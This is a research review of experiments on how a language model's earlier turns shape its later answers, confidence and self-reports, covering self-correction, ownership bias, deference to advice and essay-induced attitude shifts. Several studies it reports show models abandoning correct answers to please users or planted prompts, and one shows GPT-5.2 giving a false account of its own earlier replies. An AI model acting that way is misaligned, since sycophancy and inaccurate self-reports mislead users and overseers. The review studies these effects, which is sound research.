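| 448 problems with errors from real model solutions | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were mostly able to find the right answer but didn't use that ability. The averages hide large differences between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B with thinking off recovered from 0.4%.

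Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five collections of ordinary example dialogues, the typical example contained no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two reduced its blind spot by 76%, and models already trained to reason had a small blind spot or even a reversed one. On this account, a model leaves its error uncorrected because assistants in its training data seldom corrected themselves mid-reply, which can happen without the model treating its own words as especially reliable.

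The blind spot does not measure the ownership effect alone. As Tsui points out, moving the error to the user's message changes both the speaker and the position in the conversation, so the model starts a new reply instead of continuing one. The model also has more reason to judge an answer when the user includes it with the question.

The figures are also much smaller for errors that models made themselves. When Tsui presented such errors as the user's, models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound, because a model may miss an error out of ignorance whether the error is presented as its own or the user's. The rates are far below the 67% and 87% in the snowballing study, but Zhang and colleagues extracted each false claim and asked about it directly, which is much easier than finding the mistake in a whole solution.

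In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that models fail to correct their earlier errors because those errors are labelled as the model's own reasoning. They left a wrong claim in the model's earlier reasoning and added an exact copy as a user's message, a tool's output or a note from memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, this raised the rate at which the model named and rejected the error by 23 to 93 percentage points. The baseline had no second copy, so repetition may explain some of the rise. In a further test on one model, they attributed part of the gain to separating the claim from the surrounding text and part to the label.

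They also found that models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. So a model may leave an earlier statement uncorrected without relying on it. Conversely, models sometimes give up correct answers when a user objects.

Tests on newer models are scarce. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The score combined the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, significantly higher than the 21.7% for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the fresh session. Song excluded one run because its records could not be verified, and including it would have made this second difference significant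 too. For this model, there is little evidence that reviewing its work in the same session makes the review worse, unless the session already contains an earlier review.

### Removing the assistant's earlier turns

Models tend to do worse when a user reveals a task bit by bit than all at once. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) asks whether the model's own replies contribute to this. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on school mathematics problems by removing the replies, and accuracy partly recovered. When the replies were left in, a detail the model had invented early on could carry through to the final answer.

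Most of Huang and colleagues' study used real conversations from two public collections. Four models, including GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply with either the full history or a reduced one, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better. Replacing each earlier assistant turn with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping everything. Keeping only the latest exchange was often as good as keeping the full history. Quality dropped modestly when they removed every assistant turn and kept the user's, and it dropped severely only when they deleted the whole history. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own.

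The assistant turns in these histories came from the collections, so the models being tested had not written them. In a separate run, Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, and removing those replies often made little difference to response quality.

Huang and colleagues also looked for replies that wrongly carried something over from an earlier turn. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used a different method of plotting data, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method. A second model flagged this kind of problem in 14.3% of 729 replies from GPT-5.2. When they replaced the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 flagged cases in the three most common categories.

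That result rules out length as the cause, but it is less striking than it looks, because unrelated text contains nothing from the conversation for the model to carry over. They also repeated only the flagged cases, some of which might have disappeared on a second attempt even with the original history.

### When the question is about the model

One reply to the unrelated text was a self-report, in which GPT-5.2 apologised and wrote that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". The researchers had inserted the unrelated text, so the model relied on the conversation history to describe its own past behaviour and got it wrong. This is a single case from a spot check, and it concerns what the model had supposedly written rather than what the model is like. But the model had no other record of its earlier replies, and it also has none when a user asks it to explain an answer from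 ten turns earlier.

A remark about disliking conflict enters the conversation history in the same way as a wrong total, and researchers can insert, relabel or remove it by the same methods, but the size of its effect may differ. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), researchers gave a Llama 3.1 model the same question after different earlier turns and measured whether its previous behaviour carried over. The carry-over was low for false statements and higher for refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Refusing and flattering are closer to character traits than factual errors are, so the factual experiments may understate how strongly one self-report affects the next. However, the researchers didn't ask for self-reports in this study either.

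With prime numbers, Zhang and colleagues could say that the model knew better, because simple division confirmed the answers it gave in a fresh session. For self-reports, a fresh session can't settle whether the model knows better, because the new answer may itself be a stock phrase.

The benefit of reasoning may not carry over either. In the running-total task, the words and their numbers are still in the conversation, so a model can recompute the total without using its earlier answers. A model reasoning about whether it dislikes conflict has no such list. It can draw only on what its weights encode about its own tendencies, which may be little, and on the conversation, where its own earlier remark may be the most relevant evidence.

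## Experiments that hide an earlier answer or credit it to another model

When researchers plant an error in a model's turn, they test its response to words it might never have written. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used the model's real answers instead. They asked a question, recorded the answer, and asked again with that answer visible in the conversation history half the time and blanked out the other half. The questions were about geography, so the results apply to self-reports only by analogy, though a researcher could just as easily blank out a self-report such as "I dislike conflict".

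### One question, asked twice

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It got about 76% of the questions right. In the second turn, the model saw the question again, followed by its own first reply, with the answer either shown ("My answer is b") or hidden ("My answer is xx"). A user message then told it that another language model, trained on the same data, had answered the same question. The message included that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and its answer, which agreed with Gemma's first answer, contradicted it, or was also hidden as "xx". Gemma could then keep its answer or change it. The researchers had invented the other model and wrote its advice to suit each condition.

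The experiment had 36 conditions, which combined two ways of showing the first answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each. When both the first answer and the advice were blank, the model received no new information, so any change of answer came from random sampling or small differences in wording. This condition served as the baseline.

Kumaran and colleagues measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities of "a" and "b" just before it named its choice, rather than by asking it. Raw probabilities tend to be too extreme, so the researchers divided the log-odds by 3.3, a factor chosen to make confidence match accuracy on 40,000 other questions. For example, this turns a raw probability of 99% (log-odds of 4.6) into a confidence of 80% (log-odds of 1.39). Measuring confidence this way leaves no trace in the conversation, whereas a person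 who has just rated their own confidence will remember doing so.

The researchers compared the model's final confidence with that of an ideal Bayesian observer, which starts from the model's first confidence and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 75% confident in its first answer, which is odds of 3 to 1, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The observer divides the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, which leaves 1.29 to 1 and a confidence of 56%. If the adviser agrees, the observer multiplies the odds by 2.33 and reaches 87.5%. Blank advice leaves the observer's confidence unchanged. So does seeing the first answer again, because the first confidence already reflects whatever led the model to that answer.

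### Stubborn without new evidence

On average across three very different situations, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible.

| Advice | Changed its mind, answer hidden | Changed its mind, answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Blank | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees with the first answer | near 0% | 0% |

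(The 12% figure follows from the overall average.) Most of the difference therefore comes from cases where the model had a reason to reconsider.

Gemma was also more confident in its first answer when that answer was visible. With blank advice, its confidence matched the Bayesian observer's almost exactly when the answer was hidden, but was 0.21 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the answer was visible, although the model had no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

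They suggest that the visible answer may act as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it, in which case the model would count that evidence twice. If a model with a confidence of 0.75 treated its own answer as advice from a separate source with 76% accuracy, its confidence would rise by 0.15, to about 0.90. Double counting could therefore account for much of the effect, though perhaps not all of it.

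Three other models also changed their answers less often when they could see their first answer, by 16.7 percentage points for the larger Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 for GPT-4o and 24.5 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Reasoning before answering did not protect o1-preview from this effect, although it protected the models in the running-total experiments. Reasoning probably adds little when a model only partly recalls a latitude. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, switched more often when the advice agreed with its first answer than when the advice disagreed, so its results are weak evidence about commitment.

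### The same answer with another author

In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. The answering model changed that answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, not a significant difference. By this measure, seeing the first answer made the model more likely to keep it only when the answer was presented as its own.

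The new wording appears only in the user's second message, so the first answer apparently stayed in the model's own turn. The comparison is therefore cleaner than Tsui's, where the error also moved. The result is the reverse of what Bayes' rule implies, because another model's answer may contain information that this model lacks, and its own answer does not.

However, the message also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to ignore its answer. The original version had no such warning about the model's own first answer. A fairer test would have given the other model an accuracy of 76%, the same as Gemma's. Until someone runs that test, we can't rule out that part of the ownership effect is distrust of an unknown source.

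Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model was copying its first answer without reading the question, in which case it would copy a wrong answer too. They gave it a task that it could do perfectly, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases but changed its real answer in only 8.8%, so it does read the question.

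The model still kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time, as we would expect if it copied the earlier answer in a quarter of cases and otherwise answered afresh. Copying at that rate could not explain the latitude results, where the model never changed a visible answer unless the advice contradicted it. But a model might copy more when it is less sure, and this task was too easy to test that.

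The other experiment tested whether models rely more on text in the conversation than on knowledge stored in their weights. Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the text. The model still changed its answer less often when it could see its first answer (17.2%) than when that answer was hidden (33.2%). The bias was about as large as before according to the main text, but significantly smaller according to a figure caption. Most of it remained in either case. However, the two kinds of text were not equally accessible, because one short answer is much easier to use than one line in a list of 400.

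Of the three explanations compared earlier (character inference, copying and a habit of consistency), a habit of consistency best fits an effect that disappears when the earlier answer is credited to another model. Kumaran and colleagues also favour a drive for self-consistency. But the experiment was a weak test of character inference, because a model can infer almost nothing about what kind of speaker gave an answer when that answer is a latitude.

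### Yielding to contrary advice

But in the same data, when its first answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence after contrary advice by about 2.6 times as much as the Bayesian observer. Its response to agreement was 1.1 times the observer's, so it was not overreacting to advice in general.

A Bayesian observer abandons its answer only when the adviser is more likely to be right. Gemma abandoned answers even when its confidence in them was far above the level at which a Bayesian observer would switch.

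| Adviser's stated accuracy | Observer switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the adviser was no more accurate than a coin flip, and Gemma was told this in the prompt. It still usually dropped an answer it was 70% sure of. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models defer too much, but they point out that ordinary sycophancy should also lead a model to overvalue agreement.

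A model can give too much weight both to its own earlier answer and to advice that contradicts it. Take the earlier case of 75% confidence and a disagreeing adviser with 70% accuracy, where confidence should fall by 0.19, to 56%. If we apply Gemma's average ratio, its confidence falls by 0.48 when its answer is hidden, to 27%, and it switches answers. When its answer is visible, the contrary advice lowers its confidence by 0.38, still about twice the correct amount, but seeing its own answer raises it by 0.21. Gemma ends at about 58% and keeps its answer, which is close to the correct result because the two errors nearly cancel. On average, after contrary advice, Gemma was underconfident by 0.30 with its answer hidden and overconfident by 0.09 with its answer shown.

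GPT-4o's errors did not cancel out. When the advice was blank, it changed its answer in 35.2% of cases if that answer was hidden and in 0.7% if it was visible. When the advice was contrary, it changed its answer in more than 80% of cases either way. How firmly GPT-4o seemed to hold its answers would therefore have depended on whether a user asked it to confirm them or objected to them.

### Ownership in newer models

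Several 2026 studies test ownership in more recent models, with different designs. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same exam answer in either the model's turn or the user's message and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Across six open models, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

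Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each question in turn, so most of the answers were wrong and the model would not have chosen them. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but it added up to between 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answers, and to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the model's turn. They suggest that the model trusts an answer in its own turn because it would not have given that answer unless it was confident. This inference would be sensible if the model had given the answers itself, but the researchers had inserted all of them.

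A statement of confidence is a self-report, so this study is closer to the main question than the latitude experiment, in which Gemma was never asked about itself. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) finds that confidence read from probabilities follows the evidence for an answer, while confidence stated in words follows how ready the model is to commit to it. If so, a model that says "I'm very sure" may partly be reporting that it has already answered.

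Effects are much smaller when researchers leave the text in place and change only the stated author. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had 40 model versions rate the reliability of answers on a seven-point scale. The same answer scored only 0.1 points higher when the prompt credited it to the model being tested rather than to another model. In a second test, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, which left no room for a difference.

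Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, used moral dilemmas, which, like self-reports, have no agreed right answer. They recorded each model's preferred position on a seven-point scale. Then they presented the dilemma again with a line attributing a different position to the model ("your previous answer"), to the user or to another AI. They counted how often the model came to prefer the planted position to its original one.

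| Model | Credited to the model | To the user | To another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The word "your" caused most of this effect. For GPT-4o, removing it cut the rate from 81% to 13% in a smaller test. In the other five models, the planted position won much less often, in 12% of cases for GPT-5.4, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 42% for Qwen-3.7-Max. The gap between the model's own supposed answer and another AI's was 5 points for GPT-5.4 and 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max. Wang and Koch describe the five as newer models and link the change to efforts to reduce sycophancy. But one of them, Phi-4, came out before DeepSeek-V3.2, so age doesn't fully explain the change.

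Newer models may have learned to doubt a user who tells them what they said before. A model can't doubt text in its own turn in the same way, which might be why GPT-5.2 still showed a sizeable effect when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the answer there. However, the studies measured different things, and none repeated the latitude experiment with its hidden answers on a 2026 model.

Telling a model that it wrote an argument can also make it more likely to abandon the answer it has just given. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, had models write arguments for wrong exam answers. In a fresh session, each model answered the question, and if it was right, the researchers showed it the argument for a wrong option. Seven models, including GPT-5.1, abandoned their correct answer in 48.7% of cases on average. When the researchers added a note telling the model that it had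 written the argument itself in an earlier session, the average rose to 55.7%. The rate for the small Qwen3.5-4B rose from 64% to 83%.

Models seem to give extra weight to whatever they treat as their own writing, including an argument against their current view. A habit of standing by the latest answer would not produce this result. The note was true, but it left out that the researchers had told the model to argue for the wrong side. The comparison argument was unsigned, so a note naming another author might have had a similar effect.

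### The same question thirty times

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) found that models were less likely to repeat an earlier answer when they could see it, the reverse of the results described so far. They asked eight models the same multiple-choice question 30 times in separate conversations, and then 30 times in one conversation, where each model could see all its previous answers. They shuffled the options each time.

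When asked for a random digit in separate conversations, GPT-4o answered 7 about 70% of the time. (Satla and Nagaraj found that 7 was the most frequent choice between 1 and 10 for 38 of 43 model versions.) Within one conversation, GPT-4o spread its answers almost evenly over the ten digits. It did this by picking digits that weren't already in the conversation, not because any single call to the model had become more random.

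Vo and colleagues wrote four versions of each question. For digits, they asked for a random digit, the model's preferred digit, the only even prime number (easy), and the 50th decimal digit of pi (hard). The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the answer that was most frequent in separate conversations.

| Type of question | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 77% | 29% |
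| Preference | 89% | 68% |
| Hard fact | 68% | 39% |

On easy questions, GPT-4o nearly always gave the right answer in both settings.

The preference questions ask for self-reports, so they give direct evidence. If earlier self-reports only made a model more committed, GPT-4o should have named its usual favourite at least as often within one conversation, but it did so less often. Coherent updating over a set of characters doesn't predict this drop either, because it should leave the average answer unchanged.

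The B-score of the title is an answer's frequency in separate conversations minus its frequency in one long conversation. Vo and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of bias and a score near zero as a sign that a preference may be genuine. For example, when asked to vote in the 2024 US presidential election, GPT-4o chose Biden over Trump every time in both settings, which gives a score of zero. But a stock phrase repeated in both settings would also score near zero. So would a model that chose at random once and then copied that choice for 29 turns, if its scores were averaged over many conversations, because each option would be the first choice as often as it is chosen in separate conversations. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much the answers differ between conversations.

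Whether a model repeats its earlier answers or balances them with different ones seems to depend partly on the question. A request for a random digit calls for variety, so a model that has said 7 five times has good reason to say something else. An easy factual question calls for the same answer every time. Preferences are in between. A friend who is asked for their favourite digit 30 times will probably start to give other digits, because they will assume that the first answer was not what the asker wanted.

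The main puzzle is why GPT-4o moved between answers on the hard questions but, with blank advice, almost never changed its visible answer about a latitude. It was unsure of the answer in both cases. One difference is that Kumaran and colleagues explained why they were asking again and requested a final answer, while Vo and colleagues repeated the question without comment. A model may take a bare repetition as a hint that it was wrong, and GPT-4o readily changed its answer when given contrary advice. Both studies repeated the same question, so neither shows how an earlier answer affects the response to a different question, which is what Armstrong's coupling measures.

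GPT-4o moved away from the digit it usually chose when the same question was repeated in one conversation instead of asked in separate ones. Vo and colleagues attribute this change entirely to the model seeing its earlier answers, because the wording of the question never varied. But the long conversation also contained up to 29 earlier copies of the question. Repeating the question with every earlier answer replaced by "xx" would show whether the earlier answers or the repeated questions caused the change.

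## Experiments in which writing an essay shifts a stated attitude

Writing an essay that argues a politician is a good leader commits a model to more than naming a latitude or a digit does. Psychologists have long known that people who argue for a view they don't hold often move towards it afterwards. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o's opinion of Vladimir Putin shifts in the same way after it writes an essay about him. The model was rating a politician, so the results bear on self-reports by analogy, although the researchers did ask for its own "true perceptions".

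### Two theories of attitude change

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people find conflict among their beliefs, feelings and actions unpleasant, and reduce it by changing one of them. Festinger and James Carlsmith had participants do a very dull task, turning pegs on a board, and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task more highly than those paid $20. According to Festinger, $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 was not, so the participants paid $1 reduced the conflict by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad.

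Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the same result without assuming any conflict. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham et al., 2026) summarises it as the theory that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour and its context. An observer who hears someone praise a dull task will probably believe the praise if the person was paid $1, but discount it if the fee was $20. Bem proposed that people judge themselves in much the same way. Character inference is similar, but it uses the conversation history instead of remembered behaviour.

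Free choice matters to both theories. Festinger holds that an order justifies writing the essay and so leaves little conflict to resolve, while for Bem it makes the essay uninformative about the writer's attitude. Suppose an observer thinks a writer is equally likely to be an admirer or a critic of some politician. Both would write a favourable essay if ordered to, so reading one leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If the writer chose the side, and 90% of admirers but only 30% of critics would have chosen to write favourably, a favourable essay raises the odds to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the writer is an admirer.

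Psychologists came to see the two theories as suited to different cases. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, self-perception theory better describes people with vague attitudes, while dissonance theory better describes people whose actions clearly contradict their beliefs. Self-perception theory is easier to apply to a language model because it doesn't require the model to feel discomfort.

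### Essays about Vladimir Putin

Lehr and colleagues ran their first study in October 2024 through the ChatGPT website, with the memory feature off. They told GPT-4o that they were preparing materials for a future study and that it could "freely choose" whether to portray Putin as a good or a bad leader. They added that they already had some essays of one kind and needed more of the other. In the control condition, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution (the bell curve).

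The researchers then told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated and asked it not to base its answers on the essay. GPT-4o rated Putin on four seven-point scales, covering his overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so no rating could influence another.

Across 150 conversations, 50 for each kind of essay, ratings moved in the direction of the essay. Lehr and colleagues report the shift as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread (the standard deviation) within the groups. Compared with the control, d was 2.16 after favourable essays and 1.80 after critical ones. If the ratings follow bell curves, a d of 2.16 means a rating after a favourable essay would exceed one after a control essay about 94% of the time.

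Lehr and colleagues call their effects large by the standards of human experiments. That comparison is misleading because d is the shift in ratings divided by their standard deviation, and GPT-4o's initial view of a politician varies much less between conversations than views vary between people. In an early pilot, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership at 3.98 out of 7 after a control essay, 5.24 after a favourable essay written on request and 2.88 after a critical one. These shifts of little more than one point gave d values of 2.65 and 2.21 because the standard deviations were only about half a point.

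A rating of 3.98 is almost exactly "neither good nor bad", so neither essay clearly contradicted the model's starting view. Self-perception theory fits such cases in people better than dissonance theory does.

### What apparent choice added

A simpler effect could also explain the first study's results, because favourable text about Putin makes more favourable text likely. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect, after the text that a model can draw on when it writes. They reasoned that this effect should be the same whether or not the model had chosen which side to argue. In their second study, of 900 conversations, half of the prompts offered the same choice as before and half gave an order, such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

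The table gives the average shift from the matching control group. The unit is one standard deviation across all 900 conversations, except in the last row.

| | Under orders | With apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| After a favourable essay | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| After a critical essay | −0.81 | −1.09 |
| Gap between the two | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| The same gap as Cohen's d | 3.23 | 4.18 |

Apparent choice widened the gap by about a third, so about three quarters of the gap seen under choice was already present without it, in conditions where people usually change their attitudes little. Lehr and colleagues accept that a context window effect may explain that part. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), Lehr calls it a natural result of how models predict text, and bases the case for something more humanlike on the extra shift under choice.

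GPT-4o's choice of which side to argue was close to nominal. In a later check, Claude 3.5 rated how good a leader each essay's writer seemed to think Putin was. Its ratings of the 150 favourable essays written with apparent choice averaged 6.55 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.28. One essay on the other side would have pushed the standard deviation above 0.4, so all 150 must have taken the side that the researchers said they needed. (Lehr and colleagues discarded and reran the rare conversations in which GPT-4o refused.) A choice that comes out the same way every time is no evidence about the chooser, so a model that updated correctly on its own behaviour would learn no more from these essays than from essays written to order.

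Character inference could still produce the extra shift if the model relies on how people usually behave. Someone who freely chooses to praise a politician is usually an admirer, and a model that has learned this from human text may continue as an admirer would. This would resemble Bem's theory and would not require a drive towards consistency.

Sycophancy is a less likely explanation, because the model's attitude shifted less when the user insisted on a favourable essay about Putin than when the user had merely run short of favourable essays. A user who insists seems to care more about Putin's reputation, so a sycophantic model should have shifted more in that case.

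Lehr and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice and was then more persuaded by them. They had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on four scales: the author's apparent opinion of him, how positively the essay portrayed him, its clarity, and how satisfying it would be to a reader who agreed with it. They had planned to ask how persuasive each essay was, but Claude consistently refused to call favourable essays about Putin persuasive. Adjusting for the four ratings reduced the extra gap under choice only from 0.56 to 0.53.

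This makes a large difference in quality unlikely, but the ratings were coarse. Average clarity was about 6.9 out of 7 in every group, which left almost no room for differences, and none of the scales measured which arguments an essay used or how much it conceded. A stricter test would insert essays written under orders into conversations that offered a choice, and essays written by choice into conversations that gave orders, so that the same essays appeared with both kinds of request.

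### The dispute with Cummins and colleagues

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object first that a context window effect is not a rival explanation, because everything a model writes depends on the text in its context window, including any response to the word "choose". They add that small and apparently irrelevant changes to a prompt can alter a model's output dramatically, and that nobody treats those effects as evidence of a self. In their view, Lehr and colleagues offered no evidence that the choice effect is any different.

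To support their second objection, Cummins and colleagues repeated the first study three times, each time comparing essays the model wrote with essays supplied in the user's message. One repeat used the chat website, another used the programming interface, and the last put the whole exchange into a single block of text labelled as the model's or the user's. In every condition, the ratings of Putin shifted in the direction of the essay. The researchers conclude that the model responds to the content of the text, regardless of who wrote it.

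The repeats show that an essay can move a model's ratings even if the model didn't write it. Authorship may still matter, because the shift could be larger for the model's own essays. Cummins and colleagues also claim that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, but the ownership effect in other experiments counts against that. They repeated only the first study, in which every prompt offered a choice, so they have no new evidence on the choice effect.

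Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, reject the charge of anthropomorphism. They had described GPT-4o as mimicking human dissonance, and had denied that their results show sentience. This is a fair answer on consciousness. But the original paper also credits GPT-4o with a functional analogue of the human sense of self and the beginnings of a humanlike drive towards consistency. One can doubt both claims without accusing anyone of believing the model is sentient.

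The reply also presents new data, which Lehr and colleagues say invalidate their critics' evidence. Data on authorship could answer the second objection if they showed a larger shift when the model writes an essay than when a user supplies the same one. The first objection needs a different test, because the two prompts in the second study differed in more than the offer of a choice. The order contained "must" and "I insist", while the offer mentioned both kinds of essay and gave a practical reason for wanting one of them. Any of these differences might have caused the extra shift, so researchers would need to try many wordings of each prompt to find out.

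The pilot studies partly test whether the choice effect is specific to one prompt, because their prompts were worded differently. Most of the 12 pilots agreed with the main result, though the results were less clear in those with weaker versions of the choice. Among the first three, all about Putin, choice increased the shift in two. In the pilot on overall leadership, however, choice increased the shift only for critical essays (from 1.10 points below the control to 1.87), and favourable essays had slightly less effect with a choice than without. In the main study, the increase was about the same for critical and favourable essays. The choice effect is therefore probably not specific to one prompt, but its form seems to depend on the wording.

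### Re-enacting a famous experiment

Psychologists have described this effect for decades, including its dependence on free choice. Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that "nothing in the literature says this should be happening," which may be true of the literature on language models alone. A model trained on the psychologists' descriptions might recognise the experiment and produce the known result. The prompts never mentioned dissonance, but they mentioned a study, and their offer of a choice came from experiments on people.

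In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested this kind of explanation on other classic experiments. Some prompts named the experiment, while others presented the same task as routine. Each task also had a textbook version and a version with invented content that the model was unlikely to have seen.

The clearest case was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer before the participant answers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model followed the group in 83% of trials on the textbook version and 39% on the invented one. In some replies it gave the correct answer and then overrode it. Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

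Other effects behaved differently in gpt-oss-120B. People tend to prefer a safe option when a choice is described as gains, and a gamble when the same choice is described as losses. The model showed this framing effect only when the prompt named it. The effect was stronger on invented scenarios than on the textbook one, so the model can't simply have been reciting the published figures. Anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, didn't depend on whether the prompt named it. It was absent for facts the model knew and almost total for invented quantities, where the arbitrary number was the only information available.

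Bose's remaining experiments covered sunk costs, favouritism towards one's own group, returning favours, and people's tendency to overestimate how many others agree with them. None tested dissonance, through essay writing or otherwise. The sunk cost experiment comes closest, since people often continue a failing project because they have already invested in it. The model showed no such tendency under any condition, but it had no commitment of its own to uphold, because the prompt described the investment and the model had not made it in an earlier turn.

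These results count slightly against re-enactment as the explanation for the Putin ratings. Where gpt-oss-120B seemed to perform a known effect, it needed to be given the effect's name, and Lehr and colleagues never named one. However, gpt-oss-120B is a different model, and Bose leaves open whether stronger hints would work as well as a name. GPT-4o's answers can also change when it has reason to recognise a test. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* reports large shifts in its answers to mental health questionnaires when the questionnaire was recognisable, but small or reversed shifts on one about alcohol.

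A first test would be to run the Putin experiment with and without the word "dissonance". A more informative test would give the model a false account of the literature, in which free choice makes people's attitudes shift less. If the model's attitude then shifted less when it had a choice, the model would be following that account.

### Choosing without arguing

An essay supplies arguments as well as a commitment. After the model writes 600 words on Putin's achievements, the conversation contains those achievements and few of his failures, so a higher rating may reflect the evidence in the conversation. The essay remains in the model's context even when the model is told to use its broader knowledge.

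In one experiment that Matyas and colleagues simulated, participants make a choice but write no essay. Google's Gemma 2 played a character who rated three household products from 1 to 8, chose one of two to take home, and then rated all three again. In the original 1956 experiment, people raised their rating of the chosen product by 0.86 points when they had rated the two options similarly, and by 0.47 when they had not. Gemma 2 raised it by 0.20 and 0.02 respectively, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.12, so neither change was distinguishable from zero. It also showed no attitude change in a version of the peg-turning experiment.

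This suggests that a choice alone has little effect on a model's later ratings, and that the essays' arguments caused much of the shift in the Putin studies. The comparison is loose, though, because Gemma 2 is a different model and wrote about a fictional character in the third person.

Matyas and colleagues produced the human pattern by adding steps to the model's reasoning. In the version based on Bem's theory, the model first answered "What kind of person am I?" and two questions about the situation, and those answers stayed in the text when it acted. The chosen product then gained 1.45 points after a close choice. The self-description came before the change in attitude, but the researchers had adjusted the simulations until they reproduced the known effects. Comparing this version with the model without these steps also doesn't separate the effect of the self-description from that of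 the other two answers. The result shows that a model can behave as Bem described when it is instructed to work through the inference, but not that it draws the inference unprompted.

The Putin experiment could be adapted to test self-reports with small changes. GPT-4o could write an essay arguing that it is, or is not, patient and then rate its own patience. Asking for the rating after the model states which side it will take, but before it writes the essay, would test the effect of commitment without the arguments. The size of the shift is hard to predict from the ratings of Putin. Post-training may have given the model a stock answer about its patience that an essay would hardly change. Or the model may have so little other information about its patience that the essay becomes its main source, as the arbitrary number did when Bose asked about quantities that don't exist.

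## Questionnaires answered in one conversation and in separate ones

A personality questionnaire consists of self-reports, so it can test the main question directly. Researchers can give a model all the items in one conversation, where its earlier answers stay in the history, or ask each item in a separate conversation. If earlier self-reports affect later ones, the two sets of answers should differ.

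### Answers that a questionnaire creates

In *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement on Belief, Attitude, Intention, and Behavior* (1988), Jack Feldman and John Lynch argued that asking people about an attitude can create it. Someone who has never considered whether they are patient works out an answer when a researcher asks. They will use that answer for a later question if it comes to mind and seems more informative than anything else they think of. The two answers then agree, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that both reflect a lasting trait. Feldman and Lynch called this self-generated validity.

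A language model can easily meet both conditions. Its earlier answer is in the conversation word for word, and unless post-training has given the model a firm answer, it may have little else to base its next answer on.

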